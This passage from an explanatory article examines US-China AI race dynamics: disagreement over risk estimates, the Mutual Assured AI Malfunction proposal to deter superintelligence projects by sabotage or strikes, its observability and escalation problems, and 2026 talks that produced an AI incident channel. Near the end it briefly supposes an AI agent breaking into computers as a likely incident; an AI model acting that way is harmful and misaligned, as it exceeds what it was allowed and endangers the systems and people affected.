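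Both parties in this game agree on *r*, but governments may not. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, points out that a government that doubts the danger may rush ahead whatever its rival does. Suppose one country puts *r* at 0.25 and the other at 1.5, and the risks add up. The first country starts a project. The second then expects to lose 1.5, or 2 if it starts its own. To protect itself, it needs a response that stops the first country's project.

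### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed such a response. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others.
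2. Its rivals know this, so they watch its AI projects closely.
3. If a project seems about to succeed, they will disable it, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and in the last resort by bombing.
4. Every state expects this, so none makes the attempt.

Deterrence is attractive mainly because it requires no treaty. It would also slow both sides, whereas a race speeds them up. This is one reason *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers deterrence promising alongside cooperation.

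*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the second step is the weakest. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Progress could also be too fast for spies to follow, and the work is spread over many labs, some with several sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that states must learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, but the AI Frontiers article doubts that either country would do so accurately and in time.

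A government that suspects a breach can do serious harm by attacking on a false alarm or by waiting too long. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that the government's spies would notice a real project 80 per cent of the time and mistake harmless work for one 10 per cent of the time. Only about 30 per cent of their alarms would be real. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually hit a data centre doing harmless work, while one that waited for certainty might act after the rival had finished the model and copied it elsewhere.

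An attack could also start a war. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines on AI, or how strongly they would react to an attack on their AI infrastructure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each go to war expecting to win. Placing data centres far from cities, as the proposal recommends, would save lives in an attack but might make states more willing to attack.

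Finally, the threat of sabotage works only while data centres remain vulnerable, and every government has reasons to protect its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which they consider dangerously unstable. States could agree to keep their data centres open to attack, an option Carlsmith mentions, but a government that feared a surprise attack would be reluctant to tell inspectors where its data centres are. The threat of sabotage is therefore more useful as a backup to inspections than as a replacement, since inspectors could at least reduce false alarms.

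### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When official talks on AI risks began in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". By May 2026, alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model had revived interest in an emergency channel.

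Trump and Xi agreed to create one at their Washington summit in September, along with a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to communicate about incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions limits, inspections or other verification.

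Trump was more explicit afterwards, telling journalists that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", CBS News reports. He also said he did not want to open up American technology to China while the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". In Gan's model, a longer lead would give the United States more time to respond to Chinese cheating, which is a reason to feel safer about a pause. But China might expect to gain less from an agreement that kept it so far behind.

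The two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance, in addition to the loose understanding on human control of military AI. Rediff reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would still restrict sales of advanced chips. Nothing published from the talks limits how either country develops AI.

The incident channel could still be useful if an agreement follows, because a government could ask about a suspicious event before retaliating. But in September the White House gave no starting date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the governments had not settled which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says one likely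 trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, which no American federal law yet does.
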